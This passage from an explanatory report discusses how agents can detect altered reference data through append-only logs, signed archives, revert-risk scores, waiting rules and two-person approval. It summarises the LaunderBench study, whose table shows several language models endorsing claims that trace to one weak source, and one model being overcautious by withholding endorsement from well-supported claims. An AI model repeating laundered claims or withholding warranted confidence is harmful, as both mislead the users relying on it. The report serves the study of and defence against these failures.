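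The authority can show when a record changed by keeping an append-only log, in which software adds every change as a new entry and never overwrites an old one. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later rewrites Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. The authority could hide this by recalculating the hashes in every later entry, but then the latest hash would change too, and anyone outside who had saved the old one could show that the log had been different. If nobody outside has saved a hash, readers have to trust the authority not to rewrite the log.

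Wikipedia's revisions and OpenStreetMap's changesets supply much of the same information without the chain of hashes. An agent could learn from them that Mill Lane changed direction last night and which account changed it. Wikipedia's history is not strictly append-only. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, explains that editors with special rights can hide a revision's text, author name or comment to remove private information or extremely offensive language. A more common problem is that services copy the data without its history. A routing service that copied OpenStreetMap, for example, gives the agent a route without the date of each street's last edit.

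An archived snapshot is a dated copy kept by an outside organisation. The source doesn't have to cooperate, which is why Freilich and Kesselheim could use old copies to find unlogged changes in federal datasets. But a snapshot shows only what the source contained when the copy was made. An archive that makes a copy every day at noon will miss an edit that appears at midnight and is removed at 6 a.m.

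### Harvard's signed copies of federal data

The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School began copying the datasets listed on Data.gov because government documents "often change or go away", as it wrote in *Preserving Public U.S. Federal Data* (2025). According to its description of the archive, *gov-data*, the Lab keeps each download as a numbered version, so v2 of a dataset does not replace v1.

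Each version is a package in the BagIt format. One list in the package gives the hash of every data file, and a second list gives the hash of the first. The Lab's packaging program, *bag-nabit*, can attach a timestamp and a signature to the second list. That signature protects the whole package, because an altered data file would no longer match the first list, and an altered first list would no longer match the second. The program can also save the technical details of its request to the government's server and of the server's response.

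On 5 March 2025, somebody renamed the "gender" column in the table of veterans' health care to "sex". If the Lab downloaded the table before and after that date, v1 has the old heading and v2 the new one, and both signatures are valid. A researcher could compare the two and see the change, which the department left out of its own log. The signature on v1 would also show that a later user of the archive hadn't made up the older wording, though it wouldn't show which heading is right.

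Hardy explains in *Replication of Government Datasets and the Principles of Provenance* that users can check the signature to confirm that a copy is unchanged since the Lab made it, but not to find out what happened before then. The Lab collected its first copies in 2024, two years after the department published that table. Users also have to trust the Lab, whose staff could in principle sign a false copy. The best protection against that is another archive run by somebody else, and the Lab says in *Announcing Data.gov Archive* (2025) that it has released its software so that others can build one.

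An archive like this is more useful to an agent for noticing a change than for choosing between two values. The agent could compare today's table with the signed copy and warn the user that the heading is new and that no note explains it.

### Wikimedia's scores for new edits

Wikimedia Enterprise sends its customers "credibility signals" with each article. These include the latest editor's experience and rights, any protection on the article, and whether the subject is breaking news. Another signal, revert risk, is a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to undo the latest edit. *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use this estimate to decide whether to take the new version of an article or wait for the next one.

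The published accuracy is useful but modest. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, tested a model on a week of edits. Given one edit that editors later reverted and one that they kept, the model scored the reverted edit higher 88% of the time. But editors reverted only about 7% of all edits, so many of the model's flags were false alarms. With the threshold set to catch three quarters of the reverted edits, only 28% of the flagged edits had been reverted. Out of 10,000 edits, with about 700 later reverted, the model would flag 525 of those and 1,350 that editors kept.

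A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms and misses more bad edits. In 2024 a tester on the Wikimedia team checked about 200 high-scoring edits to English Wikipedia and posted the results in a Wikimedia Phabricator thread. About 38% of the flags were right at a score of 0.9, 75% at 0.95 and 91% at 0.99. The tester called the exercise unscientific and counted doubtful cases as mistakes. On German Wikipedia, only half the flags at 0.95 were right, so one threshold won't suit every language.

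A related model for Wikidata does better. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) reports that the model rated a bad edit as more suspicious than a good one 93% of the time, and that volunteers could find 99% of vandalism by reviewing about 30% of edits.

These models predict whether editors will undo an edit, not whether the edit is true. During the capture of Croatian Wikipedia, an accurate model would have given a high revert-risk score to an edit that correctly called Jasenovac an extermination camp, because the administrators would have undone it, and a low score to the administrators' own euphemism. Wikimedia Enterprise explains in *What are Credibility Signals* that the signals are not judgements of accuracy or truth.

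The scores also depend heavily on who made the edit. The most influential input in the model that Trokhymovych and colleagues tested was whether the editor was anonymous. Wikimedia's *Language-agnostic revert risk* describes a simpler version that works in every language and uses the account's age, its edit count and the number of user groups it belongs to. This makes sense for catching ordinary vandalism, but a long-serving administrator will look safe by all three measures.

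Another model estimates how many of an article's claims need a citation and lack one. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version in use classifies 68% of sentences correctly. To save computing time, it skips sentences that already have a citation, so it would not have flagged a claim that cited Stoner's $12 website.

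It isn't known whether AI companies use any of this. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers (*Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement*, 2026). The signals come with the articles, but the announcement does not mention whether any customer reads them. No company appears to have said that its agents withhold a fact because of a high revert risk.

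### A waiting rule and the cost of delay

An agent can also wait before using a changed entry. For example, a developer could have the agent keep using the old value until the new one has stood for 48 hours or a second person has approved it. After 48 hours, the agent would read the source again, since otherwise it could act on an edit that somebody has already removed. Rereading the source would also have kept the slur off Mapbox's map of New York.

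Wikipedia has a similar rule for search engines. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, search engines do not index a new article for its first 90 days unless a patroller has reviewed it. The rule doesn't apply to text added to old articles, so it could not have stopped the 6 Nimmt! paragraph.

The 48-hour rule would have caught the Myrnohrad edit. An agent settling the bet would have kept the intersection's earlier status, found the red shading gone when it checked again, and not paid the "Yes" side. A 24-hour wait might have been too short, because the false advance could have stayed up for about a day, according to 404 Media's timeline.

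The same rule would have delayed the 6 Nimmt! title by two days, after which the agent would have accepted it for more than a year. No practical wait would have been long enough. A second person could have stopped the agent from accepting the title, but only by looking for evidence of the tournament beyond the cited website. If that person had just checked that the citation supported the paragraph, the agent would have accepted the title even sooner.

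The rule also delays true changes, which are most of the changes to a good source. Suppose that of 100 changed entries, 98 are true, one is false and disappears within a day, and one is false and stands for a year. The invented figures below compare two uses of the rule. In one, each change triggers a $1,000 payment, and paying two days late costs $2. In the other, each change reports a closed bridge on a route that one van drives during those two days. A van that has to turn back at a closed bridge loses an hour, while an unnecessary detour takes forty minutes.

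| Effect of waiting 48 hours | 98 true changes | False, gone within a day | False, stands for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Costs $196 | Saves $1,000 | Saves nothing |
| Vans | Costs 98 hours | Saves 40 minutes | Saves 40 minutes |

Waiting leaves the paying firm $804 better off but adds almost 97 hours to the delivery firm's driving. The result depends on how often false changes occur, how soon someone removes them, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer should therefore set the wait for each action rather than for each source.

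Sometimes an agent can act at once on a change that signals danger but wait before acting on one that signals safety. An aid organisation's agent could avoid a road as soon as the war map shows it as Russian-held, but wait two days before treating a road as safe again. A false edit could then delay a convoy but would be less likely to send it into the fighting.

If every change to an entry restarts the agent's waiting period, someone who knows this rule can keep the agent on an old value indefinitely by making a small edit each day. After two or three restarts, the agent should ask a person.

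### What LaunderBench found about research agents

Good provenance for a record helps only if the agent uses it. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested in *LaunderBench* whether language models notice when several pages rest on one weak source. They call the failure "laundering" because repetition makes a guess look like an established fact.

The 100 test cases were about invented people, places and things. In each one, the model received five web pages that agreed on a claim, such as a town's founding year, and could see which page cited which. All the citations led back to one unreliable source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. In 96 matched cases, at least two independent original records supported the claim instead. The model had to answer a question and state how well established the answer was.

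Seven of the 12 models labeled the weakly sourced claim as established in 29 to 96% of cases. The other five did so in 0 to 5% of cases but still accepted 79 to 100% of the well-supported claims, so they weren't simply rejecting every claim.

But a model could pass this test by noticing that the origin sounded unreliable, without following the citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 more pairs of cases in neutral language and changed only two citations within each pair. In one version the pages shared a single origin, and in the other they rested on two independent ones. This table gives the number of cases out of 100 in which some of the models called the claim established:

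| Model | Weak origin, varied wording | Neutral wording, one origin | Neutral wording, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Only o3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers much when the citations changed. Haiku and Sonnet had done well with varied wording mainly because the wording made the weak origins sound weak. The neutral cases are a better guide to how models would handle an altered reference source, since a falsified entry will normally look like every other entry. However, Opus was also overcautious, withholding full endorsement from half the claims with two independent origins.

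Provenance can also disappear when one agent passes its findings to another. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the sourcing of the 100 weak cases, it got 97 right. They then had GPT-4o write a short summary of its findings and gave only that summary to a second copy, which wrote the final answer. The second copy called the claim established in 76 cases, compared with three when it also received the first copy's label.

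When Opus supplied correct labels, four OpenAI models endorsed none of the weak claims (400 answers) and all of the well-supported ones (384 answers). A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field. Asking the first agent to explain the sourcing in its own words also prevented endorsements of weak claims, but the second agent then accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported claims, because the first agent's summaries sometimes included extra doubts.

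This makes the labelling model a single point of failure. When a weaker model did the labelling, it mislabelled 41 of the weak cases as independently supported. The four answering models then endorsed the claim in 159 of their 164 answers on those cases.

Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of claims that spread by copying, including the extra "Wilhelm" in the German minister's name. When given pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. In ten cases, the researchers added the old Wikipedia revision in which the claim had first appeared without a source. GPT-4o-mini still endorsed seven of the ten, apparently counting the revision as another supporting source, so giving a model the edit history is not enough if the model can't interpret it. Opus endorsed none, though it sometimes remembered the true story from training.

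The main cases were easier than the web in one respect, because the model could always see which page cited which. Real pages often don't cite their sources, so an agent would first have to infer which page copied which from dates and shared mistakes. LaunderBench also had no falsified official records. A false entry in a genuine registry could pass as an original record, and correctly labeling its source would then make the answering agent more confident in it.

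### When the person making the change is authorised

A signature doesn't stop an authorised insider, because the map's software will sign a staff editor's false closure of the East Bridge like any other entry. Two-person approval addresses this more directly. The software holds the editor's proposed closure until another employee has seen the old value, the new value and the evidence, and approved the change. The log names both people. At ISW, whoever added the false advance would have needed a colleague to approve it at night, with little or no evidence.

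Requiring a second person to approve each change fails if the two people cooperate, as the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did. Suppose a map has 20 editors, and a dishonest one has a single accomplice among the other 19. If editors can choose their approvers, the dishonest editor can always get a change approved. If the software picks the approver at random, the chance falls to about 5% per attempt. Over 13 attempts, the chance of at least one approval rises to about 50%, so the software should also count refusals and report repeated ones.

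A database administrator may be able to avoid the approval screen by changing the stored data directly. Signatures do help here if the system requires two, made with keys that different people hold. The agent's software can then reject any version with only one. But both people still have to check the evidence. At Mapbox, a second person reviewed the slur and approved it by mistake.

A visible change log would not have kept the false advance off ISW's map, but it would have shown the public when the shading appeared and disappeared and which account had changed it. ISW's new notes give readers less information, only whether the day's map is provisional or final. If outsiders save the log's hashes, nobody can later erase an entry unnoticed, and knowing this may deter an insider from making a false change.

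These internal controls don't restrain the source's owner, so the remedy is an independent archive such as Harvard's, which the owner can't edit. The archive can also reveal changes that the owner never logged. The log can still show an edit that lasted only one night, which an archive may miss.

Two-person approval is hard for small organisations to staff, and it slows urgent corrections as much as false entries. One compromise lets any single editor mark an entry as disputed immediately but requires two to change its value. An agent that reads the mark can stop relying on the entry while people check it. A lone insider could still mark true entries as disputed, but the marks would be visible and would not replace true values with false ones.
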